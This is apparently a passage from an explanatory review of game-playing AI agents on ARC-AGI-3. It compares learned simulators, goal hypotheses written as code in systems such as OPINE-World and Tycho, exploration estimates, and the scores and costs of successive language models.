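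In another game, Beacon, he built a simulator with a faulty function for working out hidden information. The simulator made no mistakes in 8,156 checks on random games, but lost every game when it was used to play. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent planner exposed the fault. But that planner used the true rules, which an agent in an unfamiliar game does not have.

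No intermediate score would fix this kind of error. A planner whose simulator omits the tie-break will neglect material near the end of a game, and a score derived from the same simulator would have no basis for rewarding it.

### Games that don't state the goal

In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, finding the goal is part of the task. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and must also work out the rules and what its actions do. The score for a level is calculated by dividing the number of actions people needed by the number the agent used, squaring the result and multiplying by 100, with a cap. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25 points. The overall measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency, gives later levels more weight and has a maximum of 100.

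*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent that keeps several possible goals as written notes and turns its current best guess into a true-or-false test in Python. In one game, the player clicks cells to change their colours, and coloured keys show which colour each cell should have. The agent's test checks whether every cell has its required colour.

The planner then searches the learned simulator for actions that make the test true. If taking those actions ends the real level, the guess has worked. If something else happens, the agent stops and uses the mismatch to correct its simulator or its idea of the goal. EMPA tests suspected goals in a similar way, but only goals based on object counts. OPINE-World can test any condition it can write as code.

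The simulated reward is zero until the test is true, so it is as sparse as the game's own reward. A count of wrongly coloured cells would be a natural intermediate reward, but it could mislead the planner on later levels, where one click also changes nearby cells. The agent instead guides its search with heuristics that the language model writes. In a grid task that involved unlocking a door and picking up an object, WorldCoder's planner found no solution in 24 hours of computing, which Courtis and colleagues attribute to its lack of such heuristics. OPINE-World solved the task, but the two agents also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the heuristics.

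OPINE-World also ranks what to explore next. For each kind of object and each action, it records how often the most common result occurred. When the agent has a good account of the circumstances, the remaining uncertainty is

$$1-\frac{\text{times the most common result occurred}}{\text{number of trials}+1}$$

Three trials with the same result give 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The agent sees these figures as suggestions, so they can't outweigh the goal in a single score, as a curiosity bonus could.

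Removing this system of estimates lowered the agent's score from 78.4 to 58.2 and the number of games it completed from 20 of 25 to 12. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full agent discovered 920 different effects and the reduced agent 449. Both added nearly everything they saw to their simulators. The reduced agent failed mostly because it never tried the interaction it needed. A better reward for approaching a known goal would not have solved this problem.

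Lehmann and colleagues' system, Tycho, also represents the goal as code. Its simulator includes a function that labels each state as ongoing, complete or lost, and the planner searches for a route to a complete state. The program checks this function separately from the rest of the simulator, using the moves that ended a level in the actual game. Until the agent has won or lost, the only evidence for checking the function is that the game continued after each move. The agent can optionally give the planner subgoals or a heuristic, and it can also choose not to use the simulator.

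Lehmann and colleagues compared four ways of using a simulator with the language model Claude Opus 4.8:

| Who builds the simulator | Score | Levels completed, of 183 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the agent reasons directly | 79.07 | 157 |
| The agent itself | 85.36 | 162 |
| A helper, when the agent asks | 88.49 | 166 |
| A helper, automatically after each detected error | 83.07 | 162 |

Automatic repair produced much more accurate simulators than asking for help did, but it scored lower. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that an accurate simulator doesn't guarantee that the agent has found the goal or that its plans will help. This fits Aguilar Martín's result, but the comparison is weak evidence because each version played every game only once, and the likely range for the difference runs from about 7 points in favour of automatic repair to 16 against it. Five of the automatic runs also reached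 their limit on calls to the language model. Asking for help more clearly outscored using no simulator, by 9.4 points with a likely range of about 4 to 16.

Tycho's direct-reasoning agent scored 79.07 without a simulator. Courtis and colleagues report that the same language model scores 1.5 on its own, though at a lower reasoning setting. The agent has an organised record of everything it has seen and can search it with code, so most of the improvement seems to come from memory and tools, with a smaller part from the simulator. PRO-LONG, another agent that Lehmann and colleagues discuss, relies mainly on a searchable log and scored 94.6 with a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.

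Newer language models have removed most of these differences. In mid-2026, Tycho scored 100 on the public games with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 completed all 183 levels in 6,641 actions, 61% fewer than the human baseline. Later in the year, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with four newer models and ran each version three times. Every combination averaged at least 98.68, including those without a simulator. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 100 in 6,626 actions for about $31 of computing. Less than four months earlier, the Opus 5 run had cost about $2,986.

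These scores cover only the 25 public games, five of which Lehmann and colleagues used while developing Tycho. Every version scores close to the maximum, so the games can now show only whether a simulator or an intermediate score saves actions or money, not whether it helps an agent win. In the repeated comparison, the GPT-6.2 models took fewer actions with a simulator. The Claude models did not build one unless told to, and automatic repair reduced their actions too.
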